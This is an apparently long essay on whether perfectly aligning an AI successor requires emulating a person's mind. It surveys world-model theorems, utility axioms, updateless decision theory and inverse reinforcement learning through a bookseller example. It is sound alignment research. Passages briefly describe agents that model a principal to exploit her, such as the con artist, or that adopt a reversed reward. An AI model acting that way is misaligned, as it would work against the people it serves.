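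If the bookseller's moods and memories are among the variables that influence the utility, this comes close to the theorem Wyeth wants. A helper that served her well however anyone altered her mind would have learned how the parts of her mind that bear on her wishes affect each other. But perfect alignment may not require serving her well under every such alteration. A successor that acts after her death has to cope with changes in the world but not with changes to her moods. Even while she is alive, if someone drugged her into wanting to sell the book, a good helper might do better to ignore the new wish.

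Richens and colleagues vary the agent's goals instead. They assume a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals made of up to n steps, and for each goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. An outsider who sees only its choices can then estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

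√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with probability one half and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. For an agent with half the best possible chance of success, the goals must be about twice as long to give the same guarantee. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the bookseller has a particular reaction once in a thousand times, the error at n = 51 could be about 0.006, six times the true probability.

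The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose that when she is calm, mentioning an unpaid bill makes her anxious with probability p. The outsider tells the helper to mention it on 100 calm days and to make her anxious either at most r times or more than r times. The helper must commit to one at the start. It will pick "more than r" when r is low and "at most r" when r is high. If it switches at about r = 30, then p is about 0.3.

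A perfectly aligned successor would refuse this goal, because the person it serves doesn't want to be made anxious. The successor might still know p just as well as an agent that accepted the goal, but the proof needs an agent that will pursue whatever goals the outsider sets. The theorem also gives no useful result for agents that look only one step ahead, and Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of that kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

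They tested their method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) relaxes some of the assumptions. His agents may choose at random and need to perform well only on average. They may also see only part of the world, as a helper does when it can't look inside the bookseller's head. Such an agent must remember enough to distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions. He also shows that any two near-perfect agents that store no more than they need must sort situations into the same classes, though they may label them differently. But he points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states its goals never test. If the helper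 only has to answer the £500 offer, "attached" and "holding out" are two such states.

Older theorems about choice are weaker than these. Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if it had particular beliefs and a particular utility function. Richens and colleagues object that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. If "Margins of Misalignment" contains a theorem like Savage's, that theorem may show only that an aligned agent acts *as if* it consulted a model of its principal.

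### As the tasks multiply

Adding tasks can split a class of states, but it can't merge classes that an earlier task separated. So a helper that does more kinds of work for the bookseller has to make finer distinctions. Wyeth relies on this when he predicts that a machine in an assistance game, where it helps a person while learning what she wants, would need a full emulation of her to handle a vast enough range of tasks.

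Whether a perfect helper must distinguish all her states of mind depends on what tasks it is given. Suppose "attached" covers both remembering her mother's voice and remembering her mother's handwriting. The helper wouldn't need to tell these apart to handle any offer for the book. It might need to if asked to write the note she would have sent to the customer, and it certainly would if asked what she was thinking. So it has to distinguish all her states if its tasks include every possible question about her mind, but not if she only wants her shop and her money looked after.

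Even a helper that distinguishes all her states need not be an emulation. On Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, an emulation's states must follow one another by the same rule as the original's. If the 2025 theorem applied to every state of her mind, the helper's choices would contain enough information for someone to work out that rule approximately and build an emulation. But the helper could still be an enormous table of replies. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it in any particular way. Unlimited variety might therefore ensure that the helper's choices contain the information needed to emulate her, but whether anything has to run her mind would remain an open question.

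An emulation can also answer some questions that these theorems don't require a perfect helper to answer. Suppose the bookseller agrees to lend a book on half the days when a friend phones and on half the days when he writes. She might agree on the same days either way, or she might agree by phone on exactly the days when she would refuse by letter. Nayebi proves that knowing the exact probability of each result of each action does not, in general, settle such questions. Someone with an emulation could save its state one morning and try both the phone call and the letter from that state.

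### The con artist's model

The 2024 theorem supports the commenter who told Wyeth that any capable agent will model the people it deals with, because it holds whatever the agent's utility function is. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model of the environment is enough to find good decisions for any utility function over its variables. A model that helps someone serve the bookseller would therefore also help someone rob her.

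A con artist may need a more detailed model than the helper does. Suppose he wants to buy her first edition for £50. If she is attached to it, he promises to give it to a museum in her mother's name. If she is holding out for a higher price, he shows her a forged auction result. If she is short of money, he offers cash today, and if she is unsure, he brings a fake valuer. He has to distinguish four states, while the helper had to distinguish only three, so the detail of an agent's model is no evidence that the agent is aligned.

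If Wyeth is right that what matters is whether the model is at the core of the agent's decisions, the theorem he wished for would not be enough. It would show that an aligned agent must contain a model of its principal, but a con artist may need a model of his victim too.

"Core" also has to mean more than "consulted at every step", since the con artist constantly consults his model of her. Only the helper's aim depends on its model. If someone edited both models so that "attached" became "short of money", the helper would stop trying to keep the book and try to sell it for £500. The con artist would change his story but still try to get the book for £50.

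None of these theorems concerns that difference. Richens and Everitt take the utility function as given, and in the 2025 set-up the goals come from outside the agent. A theorem that supported Wyeth would have to start with an agent whose aims match the principal's in every situation and show that those aims depend on an internal representation of her. For the £500 offer, that representation could be a record with three possible entries. To conclude that the agent must emulate the principal, Wyeth would still need the premise that the principal's values are about as complex as her mind.

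## What can decision theory contribute to a specification of someone's values?

Anyone who hopes to write down the bookseller's values, however complex they are, needs to know what form the description should take. Decision theorists study how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices should fit together, and since the 1940s they have usually described this with a utility function. The design that Dai suggested to Wyeth as an alternative to emulation starts with a utility function and extends it to everything that might exist.

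### Where the numbers come from

The bookseller's utilities were 10 for an open shop, 6 for selling it and giving her niece the money, and 0 for a library. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes how to find such numbers, using a method that Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. We give her favourite outcome 10 and her least favourite 0, then offer her a lottery between those two and adjust the odds until she likes the lottery exactly as much as selling the shop and giving her niece the money. If that happens when the shop has a 60% chance of staying open, selling is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

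The 10 and the 0 were arbitrary. If we double every number and add 1, the outcomes are worth 21, 13 and 1. Selling at once is then worth 13 and holding out at even odds 11, so the successor still sells. Two utility functions of this kind that represent the same preferences can differ only by such a change of scale. A single number therefore means nothing by itself, and we can't compare the bookseller's 6 with her niece's 6.

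All this assumes that she judges a lottery by its average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that she will rank lotteries as if she did, provided her preferences obey four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: her preferences change smoothly with the probabilities, so no outcome is so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
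- Independence: her preference between two lotteries stays the same if someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

Mathematicians call a result like this a representation theorem. Savage's theorem is another.

These theorems derive the function from the preferences, so the successor can't learn anything from them that the bookseller's answers didn't already contain. With three outcomes, one question about a lottery was enough. If outcomes can differ in 40 yes-or-no respects, there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible outcomes, and at one question a second she would be answering for about 35,000 years. About 40 answers would be enough if each respect contributed separately to how good an outcome is. But that is a substantial assumption about her values, which the axioms don't imply and which is probably false. For example, she might want the shop to stay open only if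 her manager is still there to run it.

### The universe as a program

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) sets out a design for an agent that is a program, S. Its input, X, is a string of bits that records all its memories and everything it has sensed, and its output, Y, is its decision. Dai asks what S should be.

He first considers the purely mathematical consequences of a choice. If S returns Y when given X, every program that calls S with input X receives Y and continues from there. The choice also determines what happens in programs that call something equivalent to S instead, such as a version that another company has rewritten in a different programming language.

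Dai then treats the physical universe as a program P that calls S. A program's execution history is a complete record of how it runs. On this view, wanting the shop to stay open means preferring some execution histories of P to others.

Since nobody knows which program the universe is, the agent has a list of programs P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function U over sequences ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ that contain one history for each program. To make a decision, it considers every possible output Y. A component that Dai calls its "mathematical intuition" estimates the probability P_Y of each sequence of histories if S were to return Y. The agent then returns the Y with the highest expected utility,

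Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩),

where the sum runs over all the sequences. Dai describes this as a brute-force search for simplicity and expects a real agent to do something cleverer.

He tests the design on a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The question is whether the agent should pay after learning that the coin has landed heads.

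In Dai's program for this puzzle, the agent starts with $100. If Omega always predicts correctly, the agent's final balance is as follows.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that discarded the tails case on seeing heads would compare losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuse to pay. Dai's agent still counts the run of the program in which the coin lands tails, because its answer affects Omega's prediction there, so it pays. If its utility is its balance in dollars, paying is the better policy on average as long as Omega's chance of predicting payment is more than one percentage point higher for an agent that pays than for one that refuses.

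The design became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT, because the agent never explicitly rules out possibilities and recalculates the odds. It can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn that holds five red and five white. Its best policy is to give red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball is removed, the same probabilities that ordinary updating gives.

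In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister precisely states this design and a correction that Dai made later. The original agent looks for the best output for the input it has received. The corrected version, UDT1.1, first looks for the best policy, a rule that assigns an output to every input, and then applies it. Suppose the bookseller's successor runs as two copies, one at the shop and one at an auction, and exactly one of them should bid by phone for a certain book. If they can't communicate and each decides separately, both may bid, or neither. Exactly one copy bids under two of the four possible policies, so those two tie for best. If both copies calculate the best policy and break the tie the same way, exactly one will bid.

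### Whose decision theory?

Two successors could have the same utility function for money and still treat Omega differently, so the choice of decision theory affects whether a successor is aligned. Suppose the bookseller would refuse to pay after seeing the coin land heads. A successor that has to match her present choices should refuse too. But if asked before the toss, she might have wanted a successor that would pay, in which case her refusal looks like a mistake.

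Commenters on *Towards a New Decision Theory* disagreed about how to describe such cases. One said that an agent with the wrong decision theory distorts whatever preferences its makers give it, and that each of its mistakes can be described as an odd preference. Another objected that an agent that leaves with less money than it could have had is just losing, and that a looser use of "preference" would apply even to ripples in a pond. The bookseller's refusal could therefore be evidence of what she wants or an error that her successor ought to correct, and her behaviour alone doesn't show which.

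Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggests in *Indirect decision theory* that people could leave such questions to the AI. He first defines a utility function U(w) as how good he would judge the world w to be after an idealized process of reflection. To have the AI take the action a with the highest expected U(w), supposing that it does a, someone would have to specify what "supposing that it does a" means, which is what the two sides disagree about in the Omega case. So Christiano defines a second function, U′(a), as how good he would judge the *action* a to be after the same reflection, and has the AI maximize the expected value of U′(a). He would settle on a decision theory during the reflection, and the AI would act on its best guess about his conclusion.

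Christiano thinks U′ is no harder to define than U and perhaps easier. Worlds are so vast that he might have to become a very different person to judge one, while actions are "close to home". To judge an action, the reflection would only have to be good enough to understand the consequences that the AI itself can foresee. His main doubt is that builders of capable AI systems may need to organize the whole system around maximizing the utility of the world, and he isn't sure that U′ could replace U in such a system. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, though he isn't convinced that people must do that work themselves instead of delegating it.

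In the comments on his own proposal, Dai had suggested a related idea, in which the AI would do whatever its creator would have written, given unlimited time, in a table of the best output for every input. The result depends on the creator's decision theory. If Omega made its prediction before the programming began, a creator who considers only what her choices cause would write "refuse" in the table, since nothing she writes can change the prediction. Christiano's function U′ would give the same answer if the bookseller still thought this way after reflection. A perfectly aligned successor should perhaps respect that answer. But delegating the question to her works only as well as her reflection does, and it requires a way to find out what she would conclude.

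### Preferences over all of mathematics

In its most ambitious form, Dai's design gives the agent preferences over all mathematical structures. The agent would need these if, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed, every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai suggests representing the preferences by an ordering or utility function over combinations of sentences in formal set theory, a language that can express nearly all of mathematics. One such sentence might describe how a particular program runs, so these preferences would include the earlier ones about execution histories.

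An agent like this would try to "optimize" mathematics. It could influence any part of mathematics that depends logically on its own output and that it can reason about, but not facts such as whether 17 is even. Dai recommends this as the default setting for a general decision theory, because Tegmark might be right and because people might care about some mathematical structures whether or not they exist physically.

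Dai put this version to Wyeth under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, though Dai doesn't endorse trying it now. Wyeth replied that he isn't convinced we live in a mathematical multiverse, or even necessarily in a mathematical universe, but he called this point unrelated. Dai disagreed, because a superintelligent AI that acts as if there were a multiverse when there isn't one could waste a lot of resources, for instance on bargaining with trading partners who don't exist. Dai doubts that human researchers can resolve the question in time, and thinks nobody should base a safety plan on either answer.

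Wyeth's doubt is a good reason not to build the multiverse version soon, but it doesn't make the general approach impossible. The agent could consider only one program, or give nearly all the weight to programs that resemble the world we see. Somebody would still have to choose the weights, and that choice depends partly on values. If U is a weighted sum with one term for each program, doubling a program's weight has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling the utility of everything that happens in it. A large weight could therefore mean either that a universe is probably real or that the person cares a lot about it.

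Dai left two larger problems open in 2009. The first is uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what she knows, but a real agent might have the complete source code of Omega's prediction program and still be unable to work out what it will print. Dai assumes that the mathematical intuition can supply sensible probabilities in such cases, and he calls the use of expected utility here a temporary placeholder.

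The second problem is to translate fuzzy human preferences faithfully into exact ones about programs or mathematical structures. Wyeth considers this step impossible without executing the person's mind. This problem bears more directly than the first on the choice between emulation and specification. An emulation of the bookseller would be as uncertain about hard mathematics as she is, and she wouldn't think it misaligned for that reason. But the emulation would already have her preferences, fuzzy or not, while Dai's agent has to be given them in exact form. Whether there is a right way to make them exact depends on the nature of values.

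### Too big to state

Vladimir Nesov, who debated these ideas with Dai on LessWrong, thought that a person's preference might be definite even though nobody could write it out. By "preference" he meant what she would want on reflection with unlimited computing power, which can differ greatly from what she believes she wants. He compared it to what a program computes, since someone can have all of a program's code and still be unable to work out everything it will do.

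One comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* explains the same view by comparison with engineering software. An engineer can state a building plan and the laws of mechanics, so she can enter them into a computer, which will predict how the building behaves. She uses her preferences all the time too, but they are too big for her to state. A computer could hold them explicitly and would have the power to solve the problem they define, but no programmer could type them in.

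Dai agreed that human preferences contain a great deal of information, but he didn't see why a machine therefore had to extract them. Someone with the full range of human values might still be willing to give up all her other goals for a simple one, such as filling the universe with pleasure, and she could then write down only that goal. Nesov asked how she would find out that the simple goal was good enough. To check, she would have to compare it with her complete preference, which she can't state.

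I think Nesov has the stronger argument here, at least for anyone who wants a *perfectly* aligned successor. His view counts against writing values down by hand, but it doesn't support strong upload necessity. If the bookseller's preference is a definite object that a computer could hold, a successor could hold it without being an emulation of her.

### Do people have preferences of this form?

The bookseller's preferences may not satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose she has to decide whether to give her first edition to her niece or to the town museum, and after long thought she prefers neither. If the two options are tied, adding £50 to her niece's gift should make her prefer that option. But she may still prefer neither, even though she would certainly rather her niece got the book with the money than without it.

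No utility function can represent this. If she prefers neither the niece nor the museum, both must get the same number. The niece with £50 must get a higher number than the niece without it, and so a higher number than the museum. Philosophers say that she has a preferential gap and that her preferences are incomplete.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who has to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country where she would be materially secure but have no political freedom. She may have no common scale on which to weigh freedom against security. They cite other researchers' experiments as evidence that some people do have incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function can represent human preferences only approximately.

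Economists reply that preferences are just choices. The book has to go somewhere, so whatever she does reveals a preference, and completeness holds automatically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead regard a preference as a judgement that explains a choice. If so, she can send the book to the museum without having judged that the museum is better.

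A more serious reply is that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Suppose the niece is due to get the book and the £50. Someone offers to send the book to the museum instead, and the bookseller agrees because she has no preference against it. He then offers to give the book to the niece after all, but without the £50, and she agrees for the same reason. After the two swaps, her niece is £50 worse off. Gustafsson (2022) uses this kind of argument, called a money pump, to defend completeness, and then relies on completeness to argue for the other three axioms.

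Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with 2023 work by Thornley and Petersen. The bookseller is safe if she never accepts something worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down "niece with £50" when she switched to the museum. "Niece without £50" is worse, so she refuses the second swap and the museum keeps the book. Thornley takes no position on whether rationality requires completeness, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it doesn't.

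I find this answer convincing, but it is less of a problem for a formal specification than it may appear. Many decision theorists require only that it be possible to fill the gaps in a person's preferences without breaking the other axioms. The bookseller's gap can be filled in at least two ways. One utility function might give the museum 7, the niece alone 5 and the niece with £50 a little more than 5, while another might give the museum 5, the niece alone 7 and the niece with £50 a little more than 7. A specification could contain both functions and forbid the successor from choosing any option that both rank below another available option. The successor would then never give the niece the book alone when it could include the £50, but the specification would leave open the choice between the niece and the museum.

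The definition of a perfectly aligned successor doesn't specify what it should do when her values favour neither option, as in this case. Either option should be acceptable. But a successor with a single complete utility function might make every such choice the same way and send every rare book she ever owned to the museum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about this kind of case, in which an AI reliably promotes one outcome over another before the people affected have formed a preference. An emulation would resolve each case as the bookseller would, which is an advantage only if the way she breaks deadlocks is part of what she values.

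Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, also question transitivity, because they think a different feature can matter in each comparison. A buyer might prefer car A to car B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its looks, so that the preferences form a circle. The usual objection is again a money pump. If the bookseller preferred an open shop to the niece's money, the niece's money to the library, and the library to an open shop, she would pay a little for each swap and end up where she started with less money. John Broome instead defends transitivity by arguing that if the context changes how she sees an option, the context belongs in the description of that option, and the circle then disappears.

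Broome's move works, but if we redescribe options too freely, nearly any behaviour will satisfy the axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that one can describe even an "agent" that does nothing as maximizing a utility function. A successor could therefore obey every axiom and still be of no use to the bookseller.

People violate independence in a way that matters for anyone who gives instructions in advance. Suppose, setting aside the earlier value of 6, that the bookseller would rather have the niece's money for certain than an 80% chance that the shop stays open and a 20% chance of the library. Now add a 75% chance that a flood closes the shop and the town takes the building for a library whatever the successor does. If the successor plans to sell, the niece has a 25% chance of her money. If it plans to hold out, the shop has a 20% chance of staying open. Many people now switch to the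 riskier option, because 25% and 20% feel much the same. If the bookseller does too, then with the shop at 10 and the library at 0, her first choice implies that the niece's outcome is worth more than 8 and her second that it is worth less.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rule under which it can be rational to violate independence. Even if Buchak is right, the bookseller's successor would still have a problem, because the bookseller would tell it before the flood season to hold out, but would want it to sell if no flood came. No utility function over these outcomes determines which instruction the successor should follow. Omega's coin raised the same difficulty, since the bookseller's wishes before and after the news might differ there too.

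### When the world lacks what she valued

Even complete and consistent preferences can fail if they are about things that don't exist. Suppose the bookseller wants her mother's soul to be at peace, and keeps the first edition because she believes that selling it would disturb her mother. Her successor then learns beyond doubt that there are no souls. People in this field call this an ontological crisis, after "ontology", a list of the kinds of things that exist.

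The successor could decide that no outcome now contains a soul at peace, so all outcomes score the same on this point and it may as well sell the book. Or it could decide that the wish was really about honouring her mother's memory, and keep the book. The utility function doesn't determine which translation is right, because its author defined it over outcomes that contained souls. The axioms don't determine this, since an agent can satisfy them with either translation.

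"Soul" is an easy example, but "shop" has the same problem. An execution history of the universe might be a record of how certain fields change over time, with nothing in it labeled "shop". To define U over such histories, someone would have to specify which patterns in the fields count as a shop, and whether a shop still counts if all its customers are software.

Dai saw two ways to handle this. Researchers could study how people carry their preferences over from one picture of the world to another, and program an AI to do the same. Or they could find the correct ontology and translate the preferences into it once and for all. His candidate was the collection of all mathematical structures, which explains part of the appeal of the multiverse version. If U already covers every structure, no discovery about physics can reveal a world that U fails to cover. But someone still has to translate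 her preferences in advance for every possible world, including worlds in which her mother has a soul.

Nesov tried to avoid the translation by defining preference without referring to the world. Roughly, two agents have the same preference if they agree on what an agent should do in each state its mind could be in. This definition doesn't refer to shops or souls, so no discovery about them can make it fail. But Dai said he had even fewer ideas about how to extract this kind of preference.

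Emulation handles ontological crises better than a fixed list of outcomes does, because an emulation of the bookseller could hear the news about souls and respond as she would, though she might respond badly. A specification could gain the same advantage by including a rule for revising itself, if anyone knew which rule she would accept.

### What still has to be filled in

In McAllister's version of UDT, whoever builds the agent has to supply its possible inputs and outputs, the histories that each program might produce, the mathematical intuition and the utility function U. U only has to assign a real number to every combination of histories, so the bookseller's successor and a thief who wants her first edition could run the same algorithm with different utility functions.

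Decision theory can therefore supply the form of a specification: what sort of object to write, how to combine it with probabilities, and whether to choose single acts or whole policies. These choices determine whether the successor pays Omega. But the content has to come from the bookseller, and the theory places no limits on how U computes its numbers. U could be a table, a formula, or a program that runs an emulation of her, shows it each history and records how much the emulation likes it.

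## Can a person's preferences be inferred from her behaviour or her brain?

If the bookseller can't state her values, a machine might work them out by watching her. Engineers call this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns to act in ways that earn more of them. In the inverse problem, the machine observes someone's actions and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation.

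Most methods assume that the person acts as well as possible, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic errors, such as forgetting things, planning too few steps ahead and acting on false beliefs. A successor that mistook the bookseller's errors for preferences would repeat them more efficiently than she did. To avoid this, it has to infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it.

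### Three explanations for the cake

Suppose the café next door offers the bookseller a slice of cake or a piece of fruit every afternoon, and she always takes the cake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) would describe her as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her good sense and all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R), and at least three different pairs produce it.

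| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | What a successor should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the higher reward | Cake |
| She hates cake and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lower reward | Fruit |
| She has no preference and follows a habit | 0 | 0 | Take cake, whatever the rewards | Either |

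Watching her for longer would not settle the matter, because all three explanations can be extended to cover everything she would ever do or say. She might ask for a second slice of cake because she likes it. But if she disliked cake and her planner always picked the worse option, she would also ask for a second slice, and would tell her friends how much she enjoyed it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what she would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn from watching.

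"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the behaviour regardless. The bookseller's behaviour is therefore compatible with any preferences she might have.

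A machine that can't tell which reward function is hers also can't choose a policy that is sure to serve her well. Suppose she wants either cake or fruit, and the right snack is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If the machine always brings the same snack and it's the wrong one, she gets 2 less each day than she could have. If it tosses a coin each day, she gets 1 less on average, whichever snack she wants. That is half the worst possible loss, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann adopt a general version of this result from earlier work on corrupted rewards.

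### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. The 2017 paper's main result is that this rule fails here. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so one pair is simpler than another if a shorter program can produce it.

Suppose the shortest program for all the bookseller's behaviour is a million bits long (the numbers here are invented). Any pair of planner and reward that fits her behaviour also gives us a program for it, since we only have to apply the planner to the reward. If that step takes 100 bits, no pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. We can build one such pair by adding a few lines to the program for her behaviour, so that whatever the program does is rewarded and the planner chooses the highest reward. This is the first explanation in the table, extended to her whole life, and it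 might take 1,000,100 bits. The other two are about as short, so all three are close to the minimum.

The account that the bookseller's friends would give of her is probably longer. In one experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and those digits then affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of the bookseller's behaviour would include any such effect on her, but not the judgement that it was an error, or how large an error. A sensible account has to add many such judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture with informal support, because defining "sensible" precisely would come close to solving the problem.

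Even if they are wrong about this, we can't use simplicity to distinguish the sensible account from its exact opposite. We can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back. The new planner and reward function together predict the same behaviour and take only a few more bits to describe, but a successor that adopted that reward function would work against her in everything.

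Someone could make the right explanation the simplest by inventing a programming language in which it is a single character, but they would need to know the right explanation first. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the three extreme explanations, but not mixtures of them, such as habit on some days and love of cake on others.

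In the first explanation, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the bookseller would do and 0 to everything else. A successor that maximized this reward would do exactly what she would do in every situation, so one of the simplest accounts of what she wants amounts to an instruction to imitate her.

### How people manage it

People often infer one another's preferences, and they largely agree. If the manager sees the bookseller walk into a glass door, he doesn't conclude that she wanted to hit it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. People must therefore share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and these can't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare their result to Hume's point that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is".

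This makes the result less discouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid emulation. Nearly every adult has the assumptions, so a machine could in principle be given them without copying the bookseller. It would need to know something about people in general before it could infer her preferences.

But people agree more about glass doors than about other things. The 2017 paper cites a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. It also cites one in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk, similar to the earlier one about the flood, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Two sensible observers might therefore disagree about whether the bookseller's caution with her shop is something she values or a bias she would be better off without. A perfectly aligned successor has to get such cases right,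 and the shared assumptions may not cover them.

### If the planner is known

A common assumption is that people are "noisily rational", which means that they choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If the bookseller takes cake over fruit nine times out of ten, cake must be worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than fruit. But if she is trying to give up sugar, gives in when the tray is in front of her, and later wishes she had taken the fruit, the machine would reach the wrong conclusion and grow more confident in it with each choice it observed. Some researchers have built particular biases into their model of how people choose, such as a tendency to overvalue whatever is close at hand, and inferred the biases and preferences together, but this method only accounts for the biases they include.

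Since 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues have studied how far data can identify a reward function when the machine has the right planner. Some ambiguity always remains, and part of it is harmless. Suppose we add 3 points to the bookseller's reward whenever she enters the shop and subtract 3 whenever she leaves. Any day that starts and ends at home earns the same total as before, so her best plan for the day doesn't change.

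Another kind of ambiguity matters more to a successor that will change her circumstances. Suppose her courier is late half the time. A reward of 10 for a punctual parcel and 0 for a late one leads to the same choices as a reward of 5 for either, because both average 5. If the successor finds a courier who is punctual 90% of the time, the new service is worth 9 under the first reward function but still 5 under the second, so only the first gives a reason to pay extra. Watching her deal with several couriers would distinguish the two functions, but no such experiment can distinguish a person who likes cake from one who hates it and always chooses badly.

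Skalse and his co-author Alessandro Abate also found that even slightly wrong assumptions about the planner can lead to large mistakes about the reward. So the machine needs an accurate account of the bookseller's errors to infer her values reliably.

### What a brain scan adds

One objection is that the bookseller knows she likes cake, so the fact must be in her brain, and a perfect scan would include it. When a reader raised this objection, Armstrong replied that a scan is unlabelled data, and that someone still has to identify which parts of it are goals and which are failures to reach them. He agreed that access to the brain makes this easier, because a few labels, such as "this is a pleasure centre", might then help a lot.

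An appendix to the 2017 paper shows why the inside can matter. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting as if he holds them. She calls. She may want his money and be calculating the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging from his confidence that he will. Her move is the same, but the two programs differ:

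- In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half.
- In the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

Anyone who reads the programs can tell which Alice wants money, but only because the programmer gave a variable the accurate name "P_win". A brain has no variable names, so a reader looking for the part that represents winning would have to work out what the brain's activity refers to. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem.

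Even with good labels, it might be unclear what counts as a value. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites evidence that wanting and liking depend on distinct brain processes, so an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. If the bookseller's scan showed strong wanting and little liking whenever the tray arrived, the machine would still have to decide which to serve. Sotala puts liking first, because wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion, but calls this a preliminary conjecture. He suggests that values are concepts that group situations in which a person has been rewarded before, and that the brain marks these concepts with pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

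A brain scan could still show more than a list of choices, because it might reveal the reasons for them. Sotala gives the example of American landowners, who traditionally owned everything above their land without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that decision. A record of what landowners had previously insisted on would not have shown whether they would mind planes overhead, because that depended on what they wanted the ownership for.

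The researchers behind the following four proposals all accept that data are not enough, and each has chosen different assumptions to add.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

Armstrong later proposed building a utility function from partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison in someone's own mental model between two situations that differ in one respect, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor". Armstrong chooses to count these comparisons as her preferences, and acknowledges that nothing in the universe forces him to. This normative assumption avoids the 2017 result because it relies on mental models, which are part of the brain's workings and which behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

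The machine would first have to work out what the symbols in her mental models refer to, by checking which inner variables reliably correlate with which things in the world. It would then collect the comparisons she makes, and those she would make if asked a short, neutral question. Finally, it would weight each comparison by how strongly she holds it, generalize the comparisons to new situations and, in the simplest version, add them up.

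Suppose her attachment to the shop has a weight of 5 in favour of keeping it, and her wish to help her niece has a weight of 4 in favour of selling. The total is 1 in favour of keeping it. But she may also have preferences about her preferences. If she wishes she were less sentimental, and this lowers the weight of her attachment to 3, the total becomes 1 in favour of selling.

Armstrong could have chosen differently at many steps in this procedure. He suggests, for instance, that preferences about what sort of person to be might need to be combined by a rule other than simple addition. He hopes that such choices don't matter much, and aims for an adequate utility function because he doubts that a best one exists. A reader objected that someone might value happy conscious experiences without being able to say which physical systems have them, and that standard machine learning could hardly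 extend such a preference to every possible universe. Armstrong agreed that it can't do this yet. When he published the plan, he gave it a 10% chance, or slightly more, of leading to safe AI.

The finished successor would contain a utility function but no emulation of the bookseller. The function is hard to build because it depends on millions of answers she never gave. A machine could predict those answers with a cruder model of her, but an emulation would be the most direct way to obtain them all.

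### Ku's decision algorithm

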